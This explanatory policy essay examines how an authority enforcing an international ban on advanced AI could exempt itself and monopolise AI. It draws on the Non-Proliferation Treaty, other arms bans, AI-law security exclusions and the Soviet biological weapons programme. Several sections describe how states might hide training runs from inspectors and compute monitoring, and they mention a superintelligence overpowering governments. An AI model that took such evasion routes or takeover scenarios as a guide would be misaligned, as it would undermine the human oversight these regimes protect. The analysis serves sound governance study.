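# Enforcer exemptions and the risk that an AI ban authority monopolizes AI

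## What is an AI ban authority, and how could it be exempt from its own ban?

An AI ban authority is a body, or a group of states acting together, that would police an international ban on advanced AI. No such authority exists as of late 2026, but campaign groups, researchers and a few legislators have proposed bans that would need one. As in arms control, an authority with the power to stop everyone else from building advanced AI could use that power to become its only owner.

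Suppose two powerful states, A and B, police such a ban together. Both have signed it and send inspectors to data centres around the world, and they have persuaded or pressed everyone else to stop. A also runs a classified site with 10,000 AI chips, which its defence ministry describes as a centre for weapons simulation. Over a few weeks, engineers there train a model well above the limit that A's own inspectors enforce abroad. B becomes suspicious and asks to inspect the site. A refuses on grounds of national security, and the rules provide for no further action. A now has a system that no other country may lawfully build, even if it had no plan to build one when it signed.

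In what follows, an enforcer is the authority itself or any member state strong enough to direct it.

### What a ban would restrict

AI bans usually target superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. This is an awkward legal category because nobody can test a system for superintelligence before it is built, and published definitions set different thresholds. In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar proposed a ban. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) describes the House bill as covering only systems that surpass human abilities across most fields. An AI that equals a competent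 professional at most desk work would break the ban under the first definition but might not under the second, so an official would have to decide.

Drafters therefore aim much of a ban at the ingredients of AI, above all training compute. A developer trains a model by running vast quantities of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers. The total arithmetic this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), is a rough measure of the training run's size. Frontier training is training at or near the largest scale anyone has reached. Developers train models on specialized chips. Analysts commonly measure the capacity of this hardware in H100-equivalents, after Nvidia's H100, which performs about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision.

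The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published a draft treaty with such limits in November 2025. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the treaty would require monitoring of training runs above 10²² FLOP and ban those above 10²⁴. For post-training, the further tuning of an existing model, the ban would start at 10²³. Sanders and Casar would pause work on systems at or above 10²⁵ operations until a new federal department had written its rules. Developers passed both the 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ limits some time ago. MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4.

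Sixteen H100s, the cluster size at which MIRI's rules on chips begin, would need about two years at their full rated speed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The 10,000 chips at A's classified site, if they are H100s, would need a little over a day. Real training falls well short of the rated speed, so several days is more realistic for the classified site.

Compute appeals to drafters partly because a regulator can estimate it before a run starts, from the number of chips, their speed and the time available. It also depends on physical goods that few firms can make. Miotti (2026) notes in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines for them, and Nvidia designs most of the leading chips. Large data centres are also hard to hide. They draw as much power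 as small cities, and the Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates.

Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, offers these facts as reasons to think a ban could be enforced, and they are good reasons. But such a narrow supply chain also lets a handful of governments decide who gets chips at all. And while a satellite image shows a building and its cooling plant, it is little help in telling whether the machines inside are simulating warheads or training a language model.

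Limiting compute also has the weakness that better methods get more out of the same amount of computation. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, a policy essay for ControlAI, Leahy and Alfour give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Using figures from the researcher Andrej Karpathy, they say it may have originally cost about $43,000 to train, while an equivalent model now costs about $73. Some of that fall presumably reflects cheaper computing rather than better training methods. As methods improve, a fixed limit on FLOP would permit more capable models every year. Miotti thinks that within a few years, building superintelligence may require too few resources to be monitored.

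This is why MIRI would restrict research as well as chips. The restrictions would cover research on training across many machines in different places, more efficient AI chips, and methods that sharply reduce the compute a powerful model needs. They would not cover narrow applications such as medical diagnosis.

### What the policing body would do

An AI ban authority's first job is to count chips. MIRI's proposal would require states to gather every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 of hardware in 2025) into monitored facilities, and the policing body would track new chips from the factory onwards.

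Inspections would include routine checks of declared sites and challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspected site at another party's request. Chip-use verification, which covers methods for showing what kind of work known chips are doing, deals with sites like A's that are known to exist but have a secret purpose. States would also use their own satellites and signals interception, which arms-control specialists call national technical means.

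The body would also license training. Under MIRI's draft, a developer planning a run between the monitoring line and the prohibition line would report its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. On-site American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve, and the body could pause the run if it found the results alarming. Sanders and Casar propose punishing individual violators with up to 20 years in prison. Against states, MIRI proposes measures ranging from extra monitoring and sanctions to, as a last resort, targeted cyber or military operations.

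Most of these jobs give the enforcer something useful. It learns where the world's computing capacity is by counting chips. Licensing gives it other people's code and data. To police research, it has to employ people who know which forbidden methods matter most, and those people would be unusually well qualified to use them.

### Four kinds of enforcer exemption

An enforcer exemption is any arrangement, written or unwritten, that lets an enforcer do what the ban forbids to others. In the case of A and B it could take any of these forms:

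- Written exemption: a clause in the treaty allows A and B to train models above the limit for "defensive research", much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes five nuclear-armed states while the other members renounce the bomb.
- Procedural exemption: the treaty forbids A's training run, but an inspection needs A's vote, so no inspector ever enters the site.
- Covert exemption: A leaves a shipment of chips out of its declaration and trains the model at a site that B has never heard of.
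- Custodial exemption: the authority trains the model itself, on chips it has confiscated and with staff it hired to test other people's systems.

Rules that look even-handed can still create a procedural exemption. In MIRI's draft, the United States and China would form the first Executive Council, which decides by unanimous consensus and approves challenge inspections. Taken literally, this lets either country block an inspection of its own laboratories. The same rule protects each country from the other, and it is hard to imagine either signing without some such protection. The draft also commits both countries to run independent verification with their own intelligence services, so a refusal would at least alert the other country.

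Any state can try to cheat on a ban with a covert project. Such a project counts as an enforcer exemption only if the state's role in enforcement helps it cheat, for example because it knows where the inspectors are going next week or because its officials keep the register of chips.

Custody is perhaps the easiest of the four to overlook, since it can begin without anyone breaking a rule. MIRI would let its technical body test new models in secure conditions and keep the details secret by default, which is sensible because publishing them could help someone build a more dangerous one. Sanders and Casar would have their new agency supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Until then, somebody controls the system, and the law has to specify who, for how long and under whose oversight. Their summary also bars any "person or entity" from building superintelligence, but it doesn't make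 clear whether a federal agency counts as an entity. If an agency doesn't count, the American ban would contain a written exemption for the government that enforces it.

### Who would hold the monopoly

An exemption matters most when it leaves one party with advanced AI and everyone else without it. That party could be the authority itself, if an international body ran the only lawful frontier laboratory. It could also be a single state, as in the case of A, or two states acting jointly. If A and B agree to overlook each other's classified sites, all the checks that depend on their rivalry stop working at once, and the other signatories may have no way to find out.

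The remaining possibility is a faction, such as an intelligence service, a military command, a leader's inner circle, a company under contract to the government, or a group of the authority's own staff who copy a model before it is destroyed. Leahy and Alfour quote the chief executive of an AI company who calls AI companies themselves "the next tier of risk" for seizing power with AI. Inspectors sent by B are looking for treachery by A's government, so they may well miss a project that A's government doesn't know about either.

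A serious objection to this worry is that nobody could control a superintelligence. Miotti argues that no country has an interest in any actor, itself included, developing one, because it could overpower any government's security forces. Leahy and Alfour also call superintelligence uncontrollable. If they are right, nobody can hold a monopoly on it in the ordinary sense. An enforcer that secretly built one would be its first victim, so an enforcer that understood this would keep to the ban.

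The objection has force, but it depends on the enforcer sharing the belief, and governments have been wrong about their own interests before. It also applies only to superintelligence. Leahy and Alfour distinguish superintelligence from its precursors, meaning the chips, techniques and existing models that lead towards it, and they stress how valuable those precursors already are in war, science and software. They would prohibit superintelligence everywhere but only regulate its precursors. An enforcer could fully accept the warning about superintelligence and stop short of building it, yet still want models far stronger than the ban allows anyone else to have. An AI monopoly looks most plausible at this intermediate level of capability.

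### Where the politics stand in late 2026

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. According to Miotti, supporters of that autumn's call include Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, Steve Bannon, once an adviser to President Trump, and Admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. He also counts more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers who want binding limits, up to and including a ban.

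In the US Congress, the Sanders–Casar bill would make it national policy to seek a worldwide prohibition. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that employees of leading AI companies had endorsed the bill but that it was unlikely to pass. It was still in committee in November. Democrats won both chambers in that month's midterm elections (Landes, 2026, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*), and Sanders plans to revive the bill when the new Congress convenes in January (TechRadar, *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*). Trump could still veto it. He has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

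His administration has preferred voluntary measures at home. In September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). The accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but does not prohibit any category of AI.

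The United States has made more progress with China. In September the two governments announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said it would meet by November. The name is misleading, because the White House uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and the dialogue is about AI in that broad sense. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports the White House's claim that the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed to the term.

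US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the Dialogue's purpose in a speech shortly before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*, which relays an Indian newspaper's account, the two sides planned to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and had agreed on a direct channel to notify each other of serious incidents. The Shenzhen meeting was supposed to advance the Dialogue. It is unclear from coverage of the trip whether the Dialogue also held its own session by the November deadline.

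The Shenzhen talks produced little. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. Trump then announced "joint guardrails" with Xi. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would cover, when negotiations would start or how they would apply. Neither announcement forbids training runs or sets up inspections.

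Competition over chips has meanwhile intensified. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent says explicitly that American laboratories need to keep their lead. The US and Chinese governments, which MIRI would put in charge of a ban, have the most advanced AI to give up.

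## Do international bans usually exempt the states that enforce them?

Most international bans don't exempt the states that enforce them, at least in writing. Of eight well-known arms bans concluded between 1967 and 2017, only the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets some members keep the weapon that the others renounce. In *Disarmament as Politics*, a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, Harries (2015) writes that accepting heavier duties than other states is "not a typical feature of multilateral regimes".

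Great powers that dislike an equal ban can avoid it without an exemption, either by refusing to join or by accepting a ban without inspections. The great powers here are the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France), which would be hard to leave out of any serious attempt at enforcement.

### How the Non-Proliferation Treaty divides its members

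Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. China first tested in October 1964, a little over two years before the cutoff. India first tested in 1974, so it could join only by giving up its weapons. Changing the date would require an amendment, which under Article VIII needs the votes of all five nuclear-weapon states and a majority of all parties.

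Under Articles I and II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the non-nuclear states promise not to make nuclear weapons, acquire them or seek help in making them. The five recognized nuclear states promise not to hand weapons to anyone and not to help non-nuclear states get them. Neither article stops the five from making more weapons for themselves. They may also help one another with design, because the ban on assistance covers only help to non-nuclear states. Britain and the United States have exchanged design information since before the treaty existed.

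Article III also requires only the non-nuclear states to accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nobody is diverting nuclear material to weapons. The safeguards cover all the material in a country's peaceful nuclear activities. The IAEA had concluded comprehensive safeguards agreements with 182 states by May 2023, according to its *Safeguards agreements*.

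The five have no such obligation. Each has instead made a voluntary offer. The IAEA's *Legally bound* explains that the state lists eligible facilities and the agency chooses which to inspect. Britain and the United States list all their civilian facilities, though Britain can exclude material for national security reasons. Weapons plants stay off the lists. IAEA figures for 2019, given by the Japanese disarmament project Hiroshima for Peace, come to 11 facilities across the five countries. China and France had three each, including one enrichment plant in each country. Britain had an enrichment plant and two stores, and Russia and the United States had one store each. The agency doesn't publish how many inspections it makes there. Their agreements also let the five withdraw material from safeguards.

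These inspections were never meant to catch an American or Soviet bomb programme, since both countries had one openly. The British nuclear regulator's *Voluntary Offer Agreement* says the offers responded to fears that safeguards would put the nuclear industries of non-nuclear states at a commercial disadvantage. West Germany, Japan and Italy had pressed the point hardest. An IAEA bulletin recounts that they had already agreed to go without the bomb and would not accept inspection as well unless they had the same freedoms in civil nuclear power as the weapon states.

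An AI ban could easily copy this arrangement. A state like A in the earlier example would open its commercial data centres to foreign inspectors but leave its classified site off the list. The published inspection record would look good but omit the site that mattered.

In return, the non-nuclear states got Article VI, which commits every party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. It sets no deadline for disarmament and lists no specific measures. Jorge Castañeda, the Mexican ambassador who introduced the wording, called it an "imperfect obligation".

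The exempted states also do much of the policing. If the IAEA's board finds that a country has broken its safeguards agreement, it reports the case to the UN Security Council, where each of the five has a veto. Treaty members that supply nuclear equipment, including the five, must also refuse to sell it to non-nuclear states unless the nuclear material will be under safeguards.

### Why the other states accepted the exemption

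When serious drafting of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) began in 1967, five countries had nuclear weapons and none was going to give them up for a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the main provisions. PIR Center's *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT* (2025), a history from a Russian research institute, concludes that these two governments decided the outcome of Articles I and II. They chaired the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, where the talks took place, and in August 1967 they gave it identical drafts with no article on disarmament.

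India, Sweden and other governments wanted larger concessions from the nuclear powers. They proposed making non-proliferation depend on specific steps, such as a test ban and an end to producing bomb material. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union replied that insisting on this would make a treaty impossible. Sweden eventually gave way, and governments argued instead over how to word a general promise.

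Pressure explains only part of this, since most non-nuclear states had good reason to want the treaty anyway. Harries argues that the injustice was real but, for most countries most of the time, a much smaller threat than the bomb spreading to their neighbours. According to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), US intelligence warned in the mid-1960s that as many as 15 countries had incentives to build nuclear weapons. Only five more countries built them after 1968, and one of those, South Africa, later disarmed. Historians disagree about how much of this was due to the treaty. The exemption also protected some of its loudest critics. West Germany and Japan relied on American nuclear weapons and were asking for firmer guarantees during the talks.

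France and China fit this story less well. Dombey's *Aims, Limitations and Achievements* points out that they took no part in the negotiations, and they did not join until 1992. They still got the exemption because they had tested in time. So a state can get an exemption without helping to negotiate it, if it already has the weapon and the drafters see no way to take it away.

### What the exemption cost

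India refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In a top-secret telegram in April 1968, P. N. Haksar, a senior adviser to Prime Minister Indira Gandhi, wrote that the treaty discriminated against non-nuclear powers by "subjecting them to inspections and control, while exempting the others" (Haksar 1968, *Instructions to India's Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty*). He added that it did nothing to stop the existing nuclear powers from acquiring more weapons, and told India's delegates to argue for safeguards that applied to everyone.

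The telegram also suggests that principle wasn't India's only reason for refusing. Haksar mentions the hostility of China, which was not going to sign. He also thought it "safe to predict" that any changes to the text wouldn't go far enough, and he tells the delegates to give that as the reason for a refusal even if the text improved. IDSA's *NPT@50*, an analysis from an Indian defence institute, treats the idealism as a cover for national interest. That seems right about the motive, but the unequal text gave India a respectable reason to stay out, and Indian ministers were still using it decades later. In 2017 India's disarmament ambassador told a UN committee that the question of joining as a non-nuclear state "does not arise", according to Business Standard's *At UN, India denounces call to give up nuclear weapons, sign NPT*.

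Allies of the United States resented the treaty too. American intelligence reported that Italians disliked its "second-class status" for countries without the bomb. The German politician Franz Josef Strauss called it a new Versailles "of cosmic dimensions". Partly to satisfy such critics, the drafters limited the treaty's initial term to 25 years so that the non-nuclear states could reconsider the bargain.

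In May 1995, the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely. This was good for security, since each country could count on its neighbours staying non-nuclear, but the non-nuclear states also gave up their strongest leverage. Harries describes the extension as turning an uneasy compromise into the foundation of a permanent regime.

The non-nuclear states then looked to the International Court of Justice for leverage. In 1994 the UN General Assembly had asked the court whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was lawful. In its advisory opinion of July 1996, the judges held unanimously that states must pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith and bring them to a conclusion. This goes further than the literal text of Article VI. Harries notes that the treaty's negotiators considered and explicitly rejected making non-proliferation conditional on disarmament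 steps, which counts against the court's reading. Advisory opinions are also not binding. When the Marshall Islands sued nuclear-armed states over the same obligation, the court dismissed the cases in 2016 without ruling on the substance.

In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans nuclear weapons for every party on the same terms. No nuclear-armed state has joined. The negotiators of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty had expected roughly this result from an equal ban.

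The last three NPT review conferences have all failed to produce an agreed outcome. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the conference president called the latest failure, in May 2026, "disastrous for this regime". The exemption may not be to blame, since the main dispute in 2026 was over a sentence declaring that Iran could never have nuclear weapons, and the 2022 conference failed over Ukraine. But the exemption was still relevant in 2026, because Iran complained that two nuclear-armed states, the United States and Israel, had attacked its safeguarded facilities.

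Disarmament has also stalled. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in February 2026, and nine countries held 12,241 warheads between them in January 2025, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). That is far below the Cold War peak, but some of the nine are adding to their stocks. Yet almost every state remains in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. An exemption can evidently last for more than half a century if the states without it still prefer the treaty to having none.

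### Bans with one rule for everyone

The other seven bans contain no exemption for the great powers. What varies is whether anyone inspects them and whether they joined at all.

| Regime | Formal exemption for the great powers | Inspection of the great powers | Did all five join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty (1967), on weapons of mass destruction in orbit | None | None for satellites | Yes |
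| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Yes, for all five | Voluntary, at civilian sites they list | Yes, France and China only in 1992 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | None | No inspectorate | Yes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | None | Yes, under the same rules as others | Yes |
| Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons (1995) | None | None | Yes |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | None | Remote monitoring; on-site inspection only once in force | All signed; only Britain and France are ratified members |
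| Mine Ban Convention (1997) | None | No standing inspectorate | Only Britain and France |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | None | Would apply to those that joined | None |

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the only one of the eight that all five joined and that subjects them to inspection on equal terms. Each party promises "never under any circumstances" to develop, keep or use chemical weapons, and must destroy any it has. International inspectors verified the destruction of about 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents, most of it Russian or American. The United States destroyed the last of it in July 2023.

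The Chemical Weapons Convention nearly included an exemption. In 1989 President George H. W. Bush proposed that the United States keep 2 per cent of its stockpile until every country capable of making chemical weapons had joined. This would have created two classes of member, at least for a time. He dropped the demand in May 1991 and accepted complete destruction. By then American planners had little use for the weapons, which were dangerous to store and less effective against a modern army with protective suits. The United States could also deter a chemical attack by other means.

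Biological weapons were even less useful to a nuclear power. President Nixon renounced them in 1969, three years before the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature. The other great powers eventually joined the convention too, though at least one of them violated it. They accepted the same ban as every other party, but not inspections. A party that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where the suspect may have a veto. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections, partly because of the risk to its biodefence work.

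The landmine ban, by contrast, applies the same rule to every member. A group of middle-sized states and campaigners negotiated it outside the usual UN forum, where one objector can block a text. The United States asked for an exception covering its mines in Korea, and the others refused. It stayed out, as did Russia and China, so the treaty does not bind countries with some of the largest stocks. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have all withdrawn since the end of 2025 because of the threat from Russia.

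The nuclear test ban shows how an equal rule can still favour some members. It forbids every party to set off a nuclear explosion of any size. But by 1996 the United States had carried out more than a thousand tests, which gave it enough data to maintain its warheads with computer models and laboratory experiments that the treaty permits. A state new to nuclear weapons would lack this data. India refused to sign, partly for this reason. The treaty still hasn't entered into force because it needs ratification by several states that haven't ratified it, including the United States and China, and by Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. Its supporters say it works anyway. Kimball (2026), in *The CTBT at 30*, calls it "one of the most successful nuclear nonproliferation agreements" of the nuclear age, and testing has nearly stopped since 1998, which supports his view.

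Clauses allowing defensive work have a similar effect. The Biological Weapons Convention permits biological agents for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The Chemical Weapons Convention lets each party hold up to a tonne of the most dangerous chemicals for purposes such as medicine and protection. Any party may use these clauses, but countries with large defence laboratories benefit much more than those without. In an AI ban, a clause permitting "defensive research" would most benefit the states with the most chips and the best engineers.

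The eight treaties were chosen because they are famous, so they can't reliably show how often bans exempt their enforcers. Other agreements have set unequal limits for their members. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleship for every five allowed to Britain or the United States, and Japan gave notice of withdrawal in 1934. Still, the eight suggest that formal exemptions are rare and that equal, inspected bans that include every great power are just as rare.

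### National-security exclusions in AI law

AI law already has exemptions, but they permit a type of activity for every government rather than exempting particular states.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, prohibits some uses of AI outright, such as certain forms of social scoring, and regulates many others. Article 2(3) exempts any AI system used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a ministry or a private contractor does the work. According to the Act's recitals, a military system that someone also uses for civilian purposes or ordinary policing loses the exemption. A model that never leaves a defence ministry's own network would remain exempt.

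The Council of Europe, a human-rights organization with 46 member states, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. The United States and Britain signed on the first day. Under Article 3, parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence at all.

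Both exclusions have institutional causes that a new treaty need not share. The EU's founding treaties leave national security to each member state, and the Council of Europe's statute keeps national defence out of its work. Neither law is a ban on advanced AI. The exclusions don't prove that governments will always insist on such terms, since the chemical and biological weapons conventions apply above all to armies.

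Still, these clauses are the nearest model for anyone drafting AI law, and they would defeat an AI ban. Under the wording of Article 2(3), A could admit to training a model at its classified site, without pretending that the site was simulating weapons, and would only have to show that the model was for the military. Every party would have the same right, even a country with no AI chips, so the text would look fair.

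### What predicts an exemption, and does AI fit?

Prior possession explains why the NPT's exemption takes the form of a cut-off date, which can only protect states that already have the weapon. It doesn't explain why the NPT has an exemption, since the United States and Russia also had enormous chemical weapons stockpiles and agreed to destroy them.

The two cases differ in the military value of the weapons. The great powers thought they could do without nerve gas but not without nuclear weapons. The landmine case fits this pattern, since the United States asked for an exception for the place where its commanders most wanted the mines.

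Bargaining power seems to decide whether a state that wants to keep a valuable weapon gets an exemption. The nuclear negotiators needed the superpowers, so they wrote a treaty that let them keep their weapons. The landmine negotiators decided they could go ahead without the United States, so it got no exemption and didn't sign. The United States kept its weapons in both cases.

The first condition is missing for superintelligence because no country has one, so no date could divide the owners from the rest. Past bans on weapons that no one yet depended on are encouraging precedents. No state had stationed nuclear weapons in orbit when a treaty banned the practice in 1967, and all the great powers eventually accepted the same prohibition. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book on the dangers of superintelligence, cites the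 blinding-laser protocol as a similar precedent. The draft's first article would forbid every party to develop superintelligence. According to the annotations, the laser protocol is a weak model in one respect, since it does not try to stop anyone from testing or accidentally building the weapon.

Nobody yet has the superintelligence that a ban would prohibit, but that may change, and the models that already exist do have owners. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on MIRI's treaty work, suggests banning large training runs while letting people go on using existing models. He adds that this suits a world in which nobody has yet trained a dangerous model, and that the line would have to move if somebody had. Such a ban would work rather like the nuclear test ban, in that every country would have to stop at the same moment and the country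 with the best models on that day would keep its lead. A state that got much further than the others before the ban would have a reason to propose a cut-off date that protected its lead.

The analogy with nuclear weapons is most disputed on military value. Scher points out that a bomb gives its owner an advantage over rivals, whereas a superintelligence could kill its owner too. Miotti gives much the same reason for thinking that no government should want one. But a ban on training would also limit the weaker systems that governments do want. Scher notes that AI becomes more dangerous as it becomes more useful, so it is hard to avoid the danger and keep the benefit.

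Bargaining power is even more concentrated now than when the NPT was signed in 1968. A ban would need both the United States and China, and the narrow chip supply chain gives the United States further leverage. *If Anyone Builds It* proposes a draft treaty that binds everyone to the same prohibition. Its main concession to the powerful states is to reserve five of the fifteen seats on the governing council for the permanent members of the Security Council, on the grounds that the NPT would probably have failed without them.

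Weaker states would have less reason to accept an exemption for powerful states from a ban on superintelligence than they had with nuclear weapons. They accepted five nuclear powers because a sixth and a seventh would have made the world even more dangerous. If a single superintelligence could kill everyone, as the drafters believe, then exempting one country defeats the purpose of the ban, and a state with no AI industry gains nothing by granting the exemption. The nuclear reasoning does apply to less powerful models. A small country might well prefer two armed forces with advanced AI to twenty, and might sign a treaty that allowed two.

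## Have leading states broken or bent bans they were meant to uphold?

Yes, and the worst known case is the Soviet Union. It was one of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention's three depositaries, the governments that hold the treaty's official text and keep the list of members, yet it ran the largest biological weapons programme in history for most of the next two decades. The United States is not known to have done anything comparable, but it has used UN inspectors as cover for spying, forced out the head of the chemical weapons inspectorate and given its president the legal power to turn inspectors away. Both countries have also complied with bans that required them to destroy thousands of missiles and tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons.

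### The Soviet biological weapons programme

*The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) traces Soviet deception over the Biological Weapons Convention back to its drafting. Britain had proposed a treaty that would ban research and provide for on-site verification. The Soviet Union opposed the idea at first, but dropped its opposition in 1971 and settled the final wording with the United States, leaving out both provisions. At the end of that year, the Soviet leadership secretly approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme, and the country signed the convention the following April.

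Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, which the Soviet government set up in the early 1970s and passed off as a civilian drug and vaccine business. Together with the defence, agriculture and health ministries, it ran 40 to 50 facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Seven or eight of the plants were meant mainly for wartime and, on orders from Moscow, could have started making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year. Scientists had tested 13 agents and the means of delivering them by 1990, and were using genetic engineering to make diseases such as plague resistant to antibiotics.

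The official records are still classified, so estimates of the programme's staff rely heavily on defectors. The highest comes from Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, who left for the United States in 1992. Jonathan Tucker's 1999 article *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives Alibek's figure as about 70,000 people, including some 40,000 at Biopreparat and 15,000 at the defence ministry's institutes. In *Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek* (1999), Alibek told American congressmen that he had been responsible for about 32,000 employees and that Biopreparat had more than half of the programme's staff, which suggests a total below 64,000. The Federation of American Scientists puts the peak at 25,000 to 32,000. The top of that range matches the number Alibek gave for Biopreparat alone in his testimony, so the estimates may not cover the same staff.

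The Soviet Union took this risk for weapons that it hardly needed as a nuclear superpower, and some of its own defence officials also saw little need for them. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, says they were overruled largely because of Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who advised the Politburo, the country's top political body. Ovchinnikov feared that Soviet biology was falling hopelessly behind the West and saw that the military would pay for it to catch up. In a quotation that Zilinskas warns may be apocryphal, he said that the party would never fund ten new medicines, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Most of the former weapons scientists Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed agreed that Ovchinnikov's lobbying was decisive.

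This complicates the idea that great powers obey bans on weapons they don't need. The biological programme made little military sense, but it served the interests of the scientists and generals who ran it.

They could also claim that the Americans were cheating. Secret-police briefings told staff at the weapons laboratories that the United States still had an offensive programme and that the Soviet Union had to keep up. In fact, the United States had destroyed its stocks by 1972 and let journalists watch. But for a time after 1969, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to feed Moscow a false story that the American programme was continuing in secret. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and concluded that this deception didn't affect the Soviet decision to break the treaty.

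Secrecy protected the programme inside the Soviet state as well. According to Zilinskas, it had a higher classification than nuclear weapons because it was illegal. The Politburo left most military decisions to the defence ministry, and Leitenberg writes that military officials habitually lied to Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader. But Politburo papers prove that he knew the programme existed.

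### How the programme came to light

The first public clue came in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western intelligence agencies suspected the truth and gathered more evidence during the 1980s, but their governments didn't confront Moscow with it at the highest level until a senior insider talked. That insider, Vladimir Pasechnik, ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and, by Leitenberg's account, defected to Britain in late October 1989, more than 17 years after the Soviet Union signed the convention.

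Britain and the United States protested to Moscow in March 1990. Over the next 16 months, their leaders and senior officials raised the matter as many as 15 times. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that there was a programme, but he agreed to let British and American experts visit four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. The two sides haggled over the terms for months, which gave the institutes time to clean up and rehearse cover stories. At one site, officials cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories. At Pasechnik's old institute, they claimed that machines for milling biological agents were for grinding salt. Alibek, who was on the Soviet side during the visits, confirmed after he defected that his colleagues had deceived the visitors.

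Under American pressure, Boris Yeltsin, the first president of independent Russia, admitted in early 1992 that the offensive programme existed and ordered an end to it. In Leitenberg's scathing account, the military officials Yeltsin had promised to dismiss stayed in their jobs, and new defectors reported that the work was continuing. In September 1992, Russia signed a joint statement with Britain and the United States that was supposed to open its facilities to both countries.

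According to Hansard, the record of the British parliament, British and American officials visited four Russian sites under this arrangement in October 1993 and January 1994, none of them military laboratories. The visitors found aerosol test chambers and the remains of large production lines in hardened buildings. Russia insisted on return visits, and its inspectors chose two American plants owned by the drug company Pfizer. Pfizer was so worried about its trade secrets that Vice-President Al Gore had to persuade it to let them in. The experience turned the American drug industry against inspections and contributed to the US rejection of the 2001 protocol.

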